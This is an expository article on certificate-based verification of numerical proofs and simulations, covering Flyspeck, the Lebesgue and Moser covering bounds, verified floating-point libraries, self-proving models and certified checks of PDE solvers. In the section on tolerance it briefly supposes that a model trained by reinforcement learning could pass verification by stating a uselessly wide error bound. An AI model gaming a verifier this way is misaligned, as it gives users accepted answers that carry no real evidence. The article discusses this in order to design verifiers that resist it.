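The graph program starts from a polygon and keeps subdividing its faces. It discards a partial graph when no further subdivision could make it tame. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java program as functions in the logic of Isabelle and proved that the new version never misses a tame graph. It may keep a few graphs that are not tame, but a later step eliminates them. They had to simplify the rules for discarding graphs because complex rules were hard to justify formally, but rules that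 discarded too few graphs made the program too slow.

The search passes through about 2 × 10⁹ graphs. Carrying it out by logical inference alone would take far too much time and memory, so Isabelle translates the functions into the programming language ML, runs them and accepts the result as a theorem. The proof therefore also relies on this translation and the ML system being correct.

For each graph, Flyspeck then assumes that a matching arrangement of balls exists and derives a contradiction. The conditions on the arrangement are nonlinear, but a weaker set of linear conditions is often already contradictory. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² by a new variable y gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which no numbers satisfy.

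Irrational coefficients need similar treatment. Hales and colleagues replace x − √2y ≤ π and x + y ≤ √35, where x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0, with the weaker conditions

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6.

Adding 0.704 times the first inequality to the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. This is impossible, because x ≥ 5 makes the left-hand side at least 8.52. The multipliers are a certificate of the same kind as the dual solutions that bound a linear program. An ordinary floating-point solver produces initial multipliers, another program corrects them, and HOL Light only has to add up the inequalities in integer arithmetic. For about half of the graphs, the linear conditions were too weak, and the search program split the problem into cases.

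### Taylor intervals inside HOL Light

HOL Light has a *kernel*, a core of a few hundred lines of code that implements ten rules of inference and three axioms. The programming language's type system allows only the kernel to create theorems, so a bug elsewhere can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Because every theorem must be derived through the kernel, HOL Light cannot use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, and even the product of two numbers needs a proof.

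Alexey Solovyev, a doctoral student of Hales, wrote the procedure that proves the nonlinear inequalities. Each of its arithmetic operations returns a theorem that bounds the exact result from above or below. Take g(x) = x − arctan x on [1, 2]. The procedure first proves bounds at the midpoint and on the second derivative:

- g(1.5) lies in [0.517, 0.518].
- g′(1.5) lies in [0.692, 0.693].
- g″(x) lies in [−0.5, −0.16] for every x in [1, 2].

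Every point of the interval is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so by Taylor's theorem g differs from its value at the midpoint by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5²/2, or about 0.409. Solovyev first had to prove the theorem for several variables in HOL Light. The resulting HOL Light proof shows that g lies in [0.108, 0.927]. Direct interval evaluation gives [−0.11, 1.22], which does not prove that g is positive.

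The actual inequalities have up to six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron, and one Taylor bound is rarely enough. An ordinary program therefore searches for a way to divide the domain. Its output, which Solovyev and Hales call a *solution certificate*, is a tree that records where to split a box and where to use the sign of a derivative to reduce the number of variables. HOL Light follows the tree and proves every bound itself. If the search program makes a mistake, the formal proof fails at that point.

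A few of the inequalities have the form f ≤ 0 with equality at a corner of the domain, so an interval evaluation that includes the corner fails unless its bound there is exact. In these cases, HOL Light proves f = 0 at the corner by exact arithmetic. Near the corner, it proves that every partial derivative has the sign that makes the corner the maximum, and farther away it proves f < 0 with Taylor intervals.

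In 2013 Solovyev and Hales estimated that formal checking was about 3,000 times slower than their C++ program and would take more than four years on one computer. Solovyev greatly reduced this time with a procedure that works with large digits instead of bits and looks up sums and products in tables of theorems. The search program also determines in advance the fewest digits each calculation needs.

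The final run, in July and August 2014, used about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's Azure cloud and finished in less than a week on 32 cores. A second run at Radboud University that October took about 9,370 processor-hours on different hardware and gave identical results. Hales's ordinary program needs about 10 hours for the same inequalities, so formal checking took roughly 500 times as long.

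Hales thinks the check doesn't inherently need this much computation. Most of the time is spent on small boxes where a function is nearly 0, and the current procedure needlessly recomputes second-derivative bounds every time it splits a box. The list of inequalities is also far from optimal, since many other lists would imply the conjecture too. He suggests machine learning might find one that takes less computation to check, and he thinks the whole check could eventually run on a laptop.

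### How Flyspeck joined its parts

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is split across several proof assistant sessions, and no single session has produced the complete theorem. The main session, in HOL Light, proves that the conjecture follows from two assumptions: the nonlinear inequalities and the list of tame graphs. Other sessions prove these assumptions.

HOL Light normally accepts a theorem from another session only after rebuilding its proof. To combine thousands of results proved in parallel, the team built a modified version that accepts a theorem if its MD5 hash, a short fingerprint, matches one that another session saved. The hash covers the theorem and all the definitions and axioms it depends on. This guards well against accidents, but cryptographers have been able to construct different files with the same MD5 hash since 2004. Mark Adams, who audited the project, argues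 that an auditor must assume malicious intent.

The graph classification was a harder problem because Bauer and Nipkow had proved it in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. The team translated its statement into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there without proof. Hales and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because the statement concerns finitely many cases and could in principle be written in elementary logic that both systems share. But they consider the translation the step most vulnerable to error, and in 2022 Hales still called it the weakest link. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Solovyev took steps towards redoing the classification in HOL Light. Solovyev's experiments suggest that this would take about 3,000 hours.

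Hales also regrets starting the classification from an algorithm that he designed around 1993 without formal proof in mind. The Isabelle definition of a planar graph is a translation of that algorithm. It stores the same information about a graph several times, so the formal proof has to show that the copies always agree. He now considers it a cardinal rule never to verify code that wasn't written with verification in mind.

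### Errors in the original proof

Flyspeck corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant one was in the main estimate, a step in the written argument, and Hales and several colleagues published a correction in 2010. The formal work also exposed a bug in the Java program's use of symmetry. The 1998 computation never executed the faulty code, so its output was correct, but the bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs.

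None of these errors made the conjecture false, and the referees' confidence in the approach was justified. Flyspeck verified a revised proof rather than the 1998 one. Hales kept rewriting the mathematics to make it easier to formalise, and at one point the revised text approached 600 pages. In 2007 he adopted a new way of dividing space, due to Christian Marchal, which made the text much shorter but the computations longer. The nonlinear inequalities in the formal proof are completely different from those of 1998, so Hales and colleagues do not claim that the original text or programs are free of errors.

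### What must be trusted at each level

The numerical bounds in the proof of the Kepler conjecture have been checked in two ways. In 1998 Hales and Ferguson relied on their own interval programs and compared two independent implementations, one in C and one in C++. Flyspeck relied mainly on a small kernel. A standalone checker is an intermediate approach.

| Method | What must be correct |
|---|---|
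| Interval program that finds and proves the bound | The whole program, the interval library, the compiler, the processor and the written mathematics |
| Standalone checker for a certificate | The checker, its arithmetic library, the compiler or interpreter, the processor and the written mathematics |
| Proof assistant that checks the certificate and the mathematics | The kernel, the software and processor that run it, and the formal statement with its definitions |

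With a standalone checker, readers can ignore the search program, which is often the longest and most heavily optimised part of the code. They still have to read the checker's code and the written argument connecting it to the theorem. A proof assistant checks both, so readers only need to examine the final statement.

Every method depends on the processor, but repeated runs on different machines make an undetected hardware error unlikely. At least three groups have run every part of Flyspeck. Adams also exported the main part of the proof and replayed it in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant with its own kernel. A recorded proof of this part replays in about 40 minutes because the computer doesn't have to search for the proof steps. Replaying the proof in a second system would catch a bug in one kernel unless the other kernel had the same bug, but it would not catch a wrong definition,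 because both systems would accept it.

### A standalone checker for Lebesgue's covering problem

Two 2026 results on similar geometric problems show how the last two methods compare in practice. In 1914 Henri Lebesgue asked for the smallest convex region of the plane that can hold a copy of every set of diameter at most 1. Zeng (2026) proves in *An exact hierarchy for Lebesgue's universal covering constant* that the region's area is at least 0.834. The previous best lower bound, from 2005, was 0.832.

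Zeng uses a disc and two rounded polygons, the Reuleaux triangle and the Reuleaux pentagon, all of diameter 1. A convex region that can hold every set of diameter 1 must hold all three shapes, so it must contain their convex hull, the smallest convex set around them. To prove that every such region has an area of at least 0.834, it is enough to show that the hull does, however the shapes are placed. With the disc fixed, five numbers describe the placement.

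If the triangle or pentagon lies more than about 0.195 from the centre of the disc, one protruding point makes the hull large enough. For distances between 0.08 and that limit, 3,403 boxes cover the possible placements of one polygon at a time. In the hard case, where both polygons are close to the centre, the certificate divides the five-dimensional domain into 6,742,989 boxes. It has 6,747,165 rows in total, including the records of coverage and other data.

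For each box, the certificate specifies how to build a polygon with its corners on the three shapes. The checker confirms that the polygon lies inside the hull for every placement in the box, then bounds its area from below. If direct evaluation gives too wide an interval, the checker can use a mean-value form. It ignores any lower bound that the search program stored. It also checks that the boxes leave no gaps, since one missing box would invalidate the proof.

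The checker is a Python program that uses python-flint, an interface to the FLINT library, for outward-rounded arithmetic. The smallest margin above 0.834 is more than 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and the enclosures Zeng reports have radii below 10⁻²⁹, far smaller than that margin. The rows store some constants, such as π/5, as decimals. Zeng bounds the effect on the area by 10⁻¹⁴, also well below the margin.

A full check covers the boxes and the numerical conditions for excluding distant placements, and takes between several hours and tens of hours on an ordinary multi-core computer. No proof assistant has checked the reduction to five numbers, the geometric arguments about polygons or the Python code itself, so readers have to assess these by reading them. That is a smaller task than the Kepler referees faced, because the lower bound depends only on the three shapes and not on the more general theory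 in the rest of the paper.

### From bound to theorem in Moser's worm problem

In the 1960s Leo Moser asked for the smallest area of a region that can hold a copy of every curve of length 1 (a "worm"). Keller (2026), in *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs*, proves that the smallest such convex region has an area between 0.239 and about 0.24633. The previous refereed bounds were 0.232239 and π/12 ≈ 0.2618, so the gap is about 75% smaller. Lean's kernel has checked the full proof of both bounds.

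The lower bound follows the same plan as Zeng's. Keller chooses four worms: a straight segment, two sides of an equilateral triangle, an open U and a shallow zigzag. The goal is to show that their convex hull has an area of at least 0.239 for every placement of the four.

The first step bounds the set of placements. Keller fixes the straight segment along the horizontal axis and describes the other worms by three angles and six coordinates for their centres. Suppose H has an area below 0.239 and one worm's centre is at height y. The segment and this centre span a triangle inside H with base 1 and height |y|. Its area is |y|/2, so |y| is less than 0.478. A similar argument limits the horizontal positions, and symmetry limits the angles. All the relevant placements therefore lie in one nine-dimensional box.

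On a small part of this box, the certificate lists some corners of the worms in a fixed order. The shoelace formula assigns an area to any ordered list of points, and Keller proves that this area is at most the area of H for up to five points in H, in any order. The bound can fail for six points, because going around a triangle twice gives double its area. With six or more points, the checker must therefore verify extra conditions on their order.

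The checker then bounds the formula over the whole small box. It replaces the sine and cosine of each angle by independent variables and writes every variable as m + ru, where m is the middle of its range and u lies between −1 and 1. The formula becomes a constant plus terms in the u's. If it were

0.25 + 0.004u₁ − 0.003u₂ + 0.001u₁u₂,

for example, its value would be at least 0.25 − 0.008 = 0.242, and the box would pass. The certificate may also combine several lists of corners with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. This helps when the areas of two lists change in opposite directions, because some of the terms then cancel.

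If the bound is too low, the certificate splits the box in two. The tree has 526,164 final boxes. All interval endpoints are rounded outwards to multiples of 2⁻⁵⁶, so the checker can use integer arithmetic.

Lean turns this calculation into a theorem in two stages. First, Keller's formal proof establishes that if the checker accepts a tree, the area bound holds throughout the initial box. The kernel then evaluates the checker on the actual tree and confirms that it accepts. Together with the formal proofs of the geometric steps, this gives the lower bound of 0.239.

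Lean could have run the checker faster as compiled code, but Keller avoids this because it would have required trusting the compiler too. An automatic audit confirms that the proof has no unfinished steps and uses only three axioms, all standard in Lean mathematics.

The search program has no such restrictions. It may use floating-point arithmetic, for example to choose the weights by linear programming, as long as it outputs fractions.

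For the upper bound, Keller specifies a quadrilateral with an area of about 0.24633 and shows that every worm fits inside it. A worm that did not fit would satisfy certain inequalities. In each of 12,663 cases, the certificate contains non-negative multipliers that combine these inequalities into a proof that the worm is longer than 1.

On a machine with 64 logical processors, the two searches took 1 hour 24 minutes and 2 minutes. Checking in Lean took 3 hours 56 minutes for the lower bound and 59 minutes for the upper bound, a total of 4 hours 55 minutes, or at most about 315 processor-hours.

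| | Lebesgue's problem | Moser's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Proven bounds on the area | at least 0.834 | 0.239 to about 0.24633 |
| Numbers describing a placement | 5 | 9 (lower bound) |
| Boxes in the main subdivision | 6,742,989 | 526,164 (lower bound) |
| Compressed certificate | 788 MB | 32 MB |
| Checker | Python with python-flint | Lean's kernel |
| Checking time | hours to tens of hours, ordinary computer | 4 h 55 min, 64 logical processors |
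| Formal proof of the geometry | no | yes |

These figures show that kernel checking is now practical for a certificate with half a million boxes. They are not evidence that Lean is as fast as python-flint, because the problems, methods and computers differ. Keller's lower bound is fairly tight for these four worms. The smallest hull his numerical search found for them has an area of about 0.23944, so a better certificate could raise the bound by at most about 0.00044 without a different choice of worms.

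Keller relied heavily on AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models discovered the geometric reductions, wrote the code and the Lean proofs, and drafted the paper. Keller reviewed the results. Because the Lean kernel has checked the geometry as well, readers only have to confirm that the formal theorem is about Moser's problem. With a standalone checker, they would also have to worry about subtle mistakes in the AI-written geometry.

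### Verified arithmetic libraries

Solovyev and Keller each built interval arithmetic for one project. General tools also exist, and they differ in how they connect arithmetic to proofs and in what they leave unproven.

CoqInterval, a tool for the proof assistant Rocq, proves bounds on formulas by interval evaluation. Like Keller's checker, it relies on a proof that the interval program is sound, so Rocq only has to run the program on each new formula. Rocq can also use the processor's floating-point operations, which makes checking considerably faster. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) notes that this approach takes the behaviour of those operations as axioms. A bound proved this way therefore depends on the processor rounding exactly as the axioms specify.

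Gappa works outside the proof assistant. It bounds the difference between the exact and rounded values of an expression and generates a proof for a proof assistant to check, so users do not have to trust Gappa's own analysis. But the proof covers only the rounding in the given expression, not whether that expression is a good approximation to the quantity the user wants.

George and colleagues built FloatLib, a floating-point arithmetic library for Lean. It contains a simple but slow definition of each operation and several faster implementations. A formal proof shows that each certified implementation returns exactly the same result as the definition for every input, including infinities and signed zeros. Other theorems bound the rounding error.

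These definitions have to specify where rounding occurs. George and colleagues compute ax + b in a format with 16 significant bits, with a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact product ax is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, which rounds to 1, so a separate multiplication and addition give 0. A fused operation, which rounds only once, at the end, gives the exact answer, −2⁻¹⁸, so a proof about one program would not apply to the other.

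Some of FloatLib's theorems apply only if the result is finite, because the mathematical model of rounding has no largest number, while actual floating-point formats do and can overflow. Operations that round up or down can still produce valid interval endpoints after an overflow, since infinity is a correct upper bound. Theorems about single operations do not bound the error of a whole algorithm, so the user has to prove that bound separately. When FloatLib runs as compiled code, its results also depend on the Lean compiler being correct.

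George and colleagues also compared FloatLib with independent test software on more than 102 million cases and found no differences. Such tests matter less when a library has been proven correct, but they can still reveal a definition that does not match the standard. Tests of another number format uncovered rounding bugs in SoftPosit, a library without such proofs. An interval program built on a library with such bugs could print false enclosures even if its own code were correct.

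### Speed and the formal statement

Flyspeck's formal check took 5,000 processor-hours, about 500 times as long as the ordinary computation, which suggests that formal checking is too slow for most numerical work. It took this long even though search programs had chosen the subdivisions and multipliers in advance. So the usual proposal, to check only the certificate formally and run the search at full speed in ordinary arithmetic, may not make formal checking fast enough.

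The reply works better for some certificates than for others. Checking the 43,078 linear programs took about 15 hours, or 1.25 seconds each, because the multipliers leave only a short sum to check. With a subdivision tree, HOL Light doesn't have to work out where to split, but it still has to evaluate the functions and their derivatives on every box. Formal checking therefore takes the least computation when the certificate reduces the problem to a small amount of exact arithmetic. Keller's method is a compromise, since it still uses many boxes but needs only a simple polynomial bound on each.

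The formal work is also greater than the reply implies. Checking only the certificate in a proof assistant establishes that some program accepts some data. To obtain the theorem, someone must also formalise the argument that links acceptance to the geometry, and in Flyspeck this took far more human effort than the computation. Zeng's paper leaves that argument in ordinary prose. Keller used AI tools to write it in Lean, which may greatly reduce the effort, though he does not say how long this took.

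Faster checking does not help if the formal statement is wrong. The Flyspeck team kept its statement short for this reason. It counts points in a ball instead of defining density through measure theory, and it makes no claim about which packings reach the maximum. The team also proved a theorem that tests the definitions in the statement. One part confirms that the constant called "pi" satisfies

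|π/4 − (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n + 1))| ≤ 1/(2n + 3)

for every n, which only the true value of π does. Other parts confirm that square roots, distances and the sizes of finite sets behave as expected.

The Flyspeck team also had to keep the written proof matched to the formal one, the same correspondence that Hansen disputes for the Navier–Stokes proof. They gave each lemma a random seven-letter code that appears in both texts, so that readers could find the formal version even after either text had changed. Hales found maintaining both texts laborious. For a second version, he would require software that generates the formal text from the written one.

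Small choices in a definition can change the theorem. Keller's definition of a copy allows a worm to be moved, rotated and turned over. If turning over were not allowed, the region would have to satisfy a stricter requirement, so the lower bound of 0.239 would still hold. The upper bound might fail, because a worm might fit into the quadrilateral only when turned over. Lean would accept a correct proof under either definition, so a person has to check which one Moser's problem calls for.

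## Experiments with untrusted solvers and models that supply certificates

Keller and Zeng each built a certificate for one theorem. Routine numerical work would need a solver or a trained model that attaches evidence to every answer, and researchers have tried both since 2024.

### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, gave this goal a formal definition. A *self-proving model* receives an input, outputs an answer and then replies to questions from a verifier, which finally accepts or rejects. People write the verifier by hand and prove two properties of it:

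- Completeness: for every input, some honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the prover knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

The verifier also has to need less computation than the honest prover.

A model's *verifiability*, β, is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when the input comes from a given distribution. The model only has to succeed on average, but soundness holds for every input. A model with verifiability β gives the correct answer with probability at least β − s. When the verifier rejects an answer, the user can ask again or try another model. The rejected answer may still have been right, because a model can give a correct answer and fail to prove it.

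Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The proof is a pair of multipliers, like the −2 and 5 that certified 21 for 252 and 105, and the check is exact, so s is 0. They proposed two ways to train the model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations that ended in acceptance. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. A summary, Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, reports a verifiability of 96% for transcript learning with annotations, which add intermediate steps to the records. About 4 inputs in 100 therefore ended without an accepted proof, but no wrong answer could pass. Euclid's algorithm already finds both the divisor and the multipliers easily, so the experiment tests the training methods, not the usefulness of the result.

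The second method has had more influence. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common in training language models, as an implementation of it. There, however, the check often compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one, in which case the finished model gives users no evidence that its answer to a new question is correct. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained the verifier as well as the prover. This suits tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as judging whether code matches an informal description. But nobody has proved the trained verifier sound, so users can only measure how often it errs.

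### Tolerance, precision and width

A model can state a greatest common divisor exactly because it is a whole number. But √2.5 has no finite decimal form, so a verifier that required the exact value would reject every output. The claim needs a tolerance, such as "1.58 is within 0.0015 of √2.5". Amit and colleagues define approximate correctness using a threshold on the error, though they prove their theorems for exact correctness.

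The certificate must also have finitely many digits. A checker can read each floating-point number as the exact fraction it represents, but rounded data may then violate a condition that has to hold exactly, as the dual value 0.3334 did in the linear program. A good certificate format keeps such conditions true after rounding. Fixed precision can also destroy completeness, because if a linear system is ill-conditioned enough, no prover can write down a solution within the tolerance using 16 digits. Either the certificate must be allowed to grow with the condition number, or the guarantee must exclude some inputs.

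A model that chooses its own tolerance can pass verification every time with an error bound of 10⁹. Reinforcement learning would encourage this, because a reward for acceptance is the same for wide and narrow bounds. To prevent this, the verifier should accept an answer only if the proven error is below a limit set by the user. A purely relative limit fails when the true value is 0, because no interval of positive width around 0 has a small relative error, so the specification should also give an absolute limit for that case.

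### The Prager–Synge identity

Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, applied certificates to a kind of simulation that engineers run routinely. In cardiac pulsed field ablation, a catheter delivers high-voltage pulses that kill heart muscle wherever the electric field exceeds a lethal threshold. The model computes the electric potential u from

∇ · (σ∇u) = 0,

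where σ is the conductivity. The potential has given values on the electrodes, and no current crosses the insulating walls. Apart from its sign, σ∇u is the current density, so the equation states that charge is conserved.

The solver supplies two approximations. One is a potential v with exactly the right values on the electrodes. The other is a current F that conserves charge exactly and does not cross the walls. The current σ∇v need not conserve charge, and F need not come from any potential. Only the true current meets both conditions. If ‖X‖² stands for the integral of |X|²/σ, the theorem that William Prager and John Synge published in 1947 states that

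‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² = ‖σ∇v − F‖².

To prove it, write σ∇v − F as the sum of σ∇v − σ∇u and σ∇u − F. Squaring the sum gives the left-hand side plus twice the integral of

∇(v − u) · (σ∇u − F).

Integration by parts splits this integral into a volume term and a boundary term. The volume term contains the divergence of σ∇u − F, which is 0 because both currents conserve charge. The boundary term multiplies v − u by the flow of σ∇u − F through the boundary. This term is also 0, because v − u is 0 on the electrodes and the flow is 0 on the walls, so the integral is 0.

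The two errors are thus the legs of a right triangle with hypotenuse η = ‖σ∇v − F‖, so neither can exceed η. A checker can compute η without knowing u, because the formula uses only fields that the solver has supplied.

A rod shows the identity in numbers. It has two pieces of length 1 and cross-section 1, with conductivities 1 and 3, and a voltage of 1 across it. The true voltage drops are 0.75 and 0.25, and the current is 0.75 throughout. Suppose a solver returns drops of 0.7 and 0.3 and a current of 0.76. Then σ∇v is 0.7 in the first piece and 0.9 in the second, so

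η² = (0.7 − 0.76)² + (0.9 − 0.76)²/3 ≈ 0.01013.

The true squared errors are 0.01 for the potential and about 0.00013 for the current, which add up to the same number.

The same fields bound the conductance, which is the reciprocal of the impedance. At 1 volt, the conductance equals ‖σ∇u‖². An error in v can only add energy, so ‖σ∇v‖² = 0.49 + 0.27 = 0.76 is an upper bound on the rod's true conductance of 0.75. If Φ is the total current that F carries away from the electrode, Φ²/‖F‖² is a lower bound. For the rod, this lower bound is exactly 0.75, because a conserved current in it must be constant. In general, the error in both bounds is proportional to η², so a relative error of 10⁻⁴ in the fields gives an error of about 10⁻⁸ in the impedance.

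Because u solves the differential equation itself, and not a version on a grid, the bound includes the discretisation error.

### A checker for ablation simulations

The certificate stores v and, instead of F, a *stream function* ψ whose derivatives give the components of F. Any ψ produces a current that conserves charge, because the mixed second derivatives of ψ cancel. Rounding the stored values therefore changes the current slightly but cannot break conservation. No current crosses a wall if ψ is constant along it, and a program can check that ψ is constant by comparing floating-point numbers for equality.

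Dovelos wrote a checker that never runs a solver. It compares the grid with the specified geometry and tests every boundary value. Then it reconstructs the polynomials on each grid cell and encloses the integrals in 256-bit ball arithmetic. The checker rejects its input if a single boundary value is changed by 10⁻⁹. The trusted base includes about 790 lines of Python for the checker, about 220 for the specification, and the libraries python-flint and NumPy.

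If the solver also reports an impedance, the checker compares it with the proven interval. The checker certifies the reported value if the interval proves it to within the user's tolerance, and refutes the value if it lies outside the interval. If the value lies inside the interval but the interval is too wide to prove it, the value counts as unsupported, so a loose certificate doesn't help a claim get certified.

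The 256-bit checker takes longer than the solver. A second version works on whole arrays of cells in double precision and bounds its own rounding errors. It is much faster but adds about 600 lines to the trusted base.

| Grid spacing near the electrode | Solving | Fast check | Share of solving time | 256-bit check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 2.2 s | 0.33 s | 15% | 5.6 s |
| 0.25 mm | 9.5 s | 1.09 s | 11% | 17.8 s |
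| 0.125 mm | 52.8 s | 3.58 s | 6.8% | 59.8 s |
| 0.0625 mm | 333 s | 13.2 s | 4.0% | not run |

The share falls because checking time grows in proportion to the number of cells and solving time grows faster.

For one electrode touching the heart muscle, the proven impedance lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. The checker also bounds the root-mean-square field in each ring of tissue 0.25 mm wide. At 1000 volts and a threshold of 700 volts per centimetre, the lesion's depth is proven to be between 3.50 and 3.75 mm. This depth is based on ring averages, so a ring that counts as spared may contain points above the threshold, and the result does not prove that neighbouring tissue is safe.

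Seventeen certificates are enough to prove the same depths for every ratio of blood to tissue conductivity between 1.7 and 3.75. A weighted average of two valid potentials still has the right electrode values, and a weighted average of two valid currents still conserves charge. Neither condition depends on the conductivity, so an average of neighbouring certificates is a valid certificate for every ratio between them. The 17 solves took 154 seconds, and the fast check took 30 seconds.

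Numerical error is a small part of the uncertainty about a real lesion. Varying the threshold between 600 and 800 volts per centimetre widens the depth range to 3.25–4.25 mm, and published estimates of the threshold differ by more than that. For a two-electrode catheter, the certificates prove that 550 volts produce a lesion 3 mm deep in Dovelos's model, while an earlier published model requires 700 volts for the same depth. The certificates rule out numerical error in Dovelos's computation as the cause of this difference. It could still come from the catheter's geometry, parts of which he had to assume, from the conductivities, or from an error in the other computation.

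### Solvers of the wrong equations

Engineers usually test a simulation with a *grid convergence study*. They solve the problem on several increasingly fine grids, check that the changes between solutions shrink at a steady rate, and estimate an error band from the last changes. This estimate relies only on comparisons among the solver's own results.

Dovelos made two faulty versions of his solver. One swapped the conductivities of blood and tissue, and the other dropped a factor that accounts for the rotational symmetry. Both converged cleanly, with narrow bands around 136.806 and 0.393 ohms respectively. The checker's interval for the solver with the missing factor was 40.3 to 145.4 ohms, which excludes 0.393 and so refutes the claim. For the solver with swapped conductivities, the interval was 88.6 to 220.9 ohms, which contains 136.806 but is too wide to support the narrow band. The correct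 solver's interval on that grid was ten million times narrower. A correct but inaccurate solver can also make an unsupported claim, so that verdict is a reason to look for a problem but doesn't identify it.

Convergence studies gave narrower error bands on grids refined towards the corners of the electrode. Their bands for the field in two rings were about ±10⁻⁵% wide, compared with certified bounds of ±0.3% and ±7%. The certified bounds are pessimistic because each uses the error of the whole solution. On uniform grids, the field at the electrode's edge changed more with each refinement, and the standard formula, applied anyway, gave a band that missed the true value. The certified interval contained the true value but ran from 3306 to 8027 volts per centimetre, which is useful only as a warning about the grid.

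In a companion paper, *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) used the same checker on programs he had not written. FEniCSx, a widely used package for differential equations, computed both fields and received the same bounds as his own solver. Most programs return only a potential, so an untrusted *adapter* fits a stream function to it. This amounts to solving a second problem, which takes about as long as the first. The upper bound on the impedance then comes from the adapter alone, and the solver's quality affects only the lower bound and η. Even a potential set to 0 away from the boundary received an upper bound correct to four decimals.

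He then introduced five one-line bugs into a correct solver written by the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The true impedance is about 93.95 ohms.

| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Certified interval (ohms) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated, not grounded | 94.16 | none | rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | none | rejected |
| Conductivities swapped | 136.7 | 88.62–93.98 | refuted |
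| Symmetry factor missing | 0.393 | 40.34–93.98 | refuted |
| Factor 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | 93.90–93.98 | refuted |

All five versions passed a grid convergence study. The first is the hardest to notice because its result is only 0.2% off, but the checker caught it through a wrong boundary value. Swapped conductivities now led to a refutation because the adapter used the specified conductivities. In the first paper, the faulty solver had fitted its current with the wrong ones.

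The Claude program without the bugs had 88 lines, and the checker certified its impedance to 0.1%. Two programs came from Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters. One crashed but reported success to the operating system. The other, 814 lines long, set the boundary values but never passed them to the equations. Its potential was 0 everywhere except on the boundary, and it reported an impedance of less than 0.0001 ohms. This value changed smoothly as the grid was refined, so it passed a convergence study, but the checker found it unsupported. Someone who knew only the rough size of the answer would also have caught this error, but would have missed four of the five bugs. Three programs are too few to estimate how often language models write correct solvers.

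### Learned surrogates

A *surrogate* is a model trained on solved examples to predict the solution for new inputs. Dovelos trained small neural networks to predict both fields from the conductivity ratio and, in one version, also the electrode's length. The networks output coefficients for 6 or 12 patterns extracted from the training solutions, rather than a separate value for each grid point. This format fixes the boundary values, so every prediction is a valid certificate.

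He compared the certified intervals with 90% conformal intervals, which he calibrated on separate examples from the training range.

| Surrogate and test inputs | Tests | Relative width of the certified interval | Conformal intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside the training range | 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| One input, outside | 6 | 0.8% to 15% | 0 |
| Two inputs, inside | 12 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 |
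| Two inputs, outside | 8 | 0.27% to 25% | 0 |

Every certified interval contained the true value, as the theorem requires. Outside the training range, the certified intervals widened with the errors, while the conformal ones kept their calibrated width and missed the true value all 14 times. A prediction takes about a millisecond and the fast check about a second, so certification removes much of the speed advantage. The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly, and the checker proved that value wrong in every test. The value computed from the predicted fields was far more accurate.

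Dovelos also trained a larger model, a Fourier neural operator, which predicts a whole field at once. It output both fields freely at every grid point and did badly. Its median error in the potential was only 0.36 millivolts on one test with 1 volt applied, but the certified intervals were at least a thousand times wider than the impedance, and the impedance computed from its potential was 98–99% too low. Small errors in the potential matter because the grid has cells as thin as a nanometre near the electrode's corners. An error of 0.1 millivolts between the two sides of such a cell creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre, and the energy depends on the square of the field. Training on the energy of the error narrowed the intervals about tenfold. Projecting the original operator's outputs onto the 12 patterns narrowed them to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance, still too wide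 to be useful.

The operators were untuned and had at most 64 training examples, so their results don't show what such models can achieve. The successful surrogates used patterns from accurate solutions of nearly the same problem, an advantage that is hard to transfer. Given those patterns, solving for 12 coefficients by ordinary methods would also give a certificate, without any network.

All of these results concern steady conduction with constant conductivities and rotational symmetry, which reduces the problem to two dimensions. The proof of the Prager–Synge identity requires a linear equation. Dovelos expects a similar method to work when conductivity rises with the field, and in three dimensions if a vector potential replaces the stream function, but he has not built either. The checker, his solver and the adapter share the code that decides which grid points lie on which boundary,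 so a mistake there could affect all three. Wrong units or a wrong electrode length in the specification would produce a valid certificate for a different device.

### Error bounds for physics-informed networks

A *physics-informed neural network* solves a differential equation by reducing the residual at sample points, as did the networks that found profiles for fluid flows. In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) proved a bound on the error of such networks for ordinary differential equations without using the true solution.

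The standard argument behind such bounds is short. Take x′ = f(x), where f has Lipschitz constant L, and a network that starts at the right value and has a residual of at most δ. The residual adds error at a rate of at most δ, and the equation magnifies the existing error at a rate of at most L. The error at time t is therefore at most

δ(e^(Lt) − 1)/L.

With L = 1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.0017 at t = 1 and 22 at t = 10. For x′ = −x this is far too pessimistic, because errors shrink over time. A proof that uses this fact gives a bound of 0.001 for all times. How tight the certificate is therefore depends on how well its constants describe the equation.

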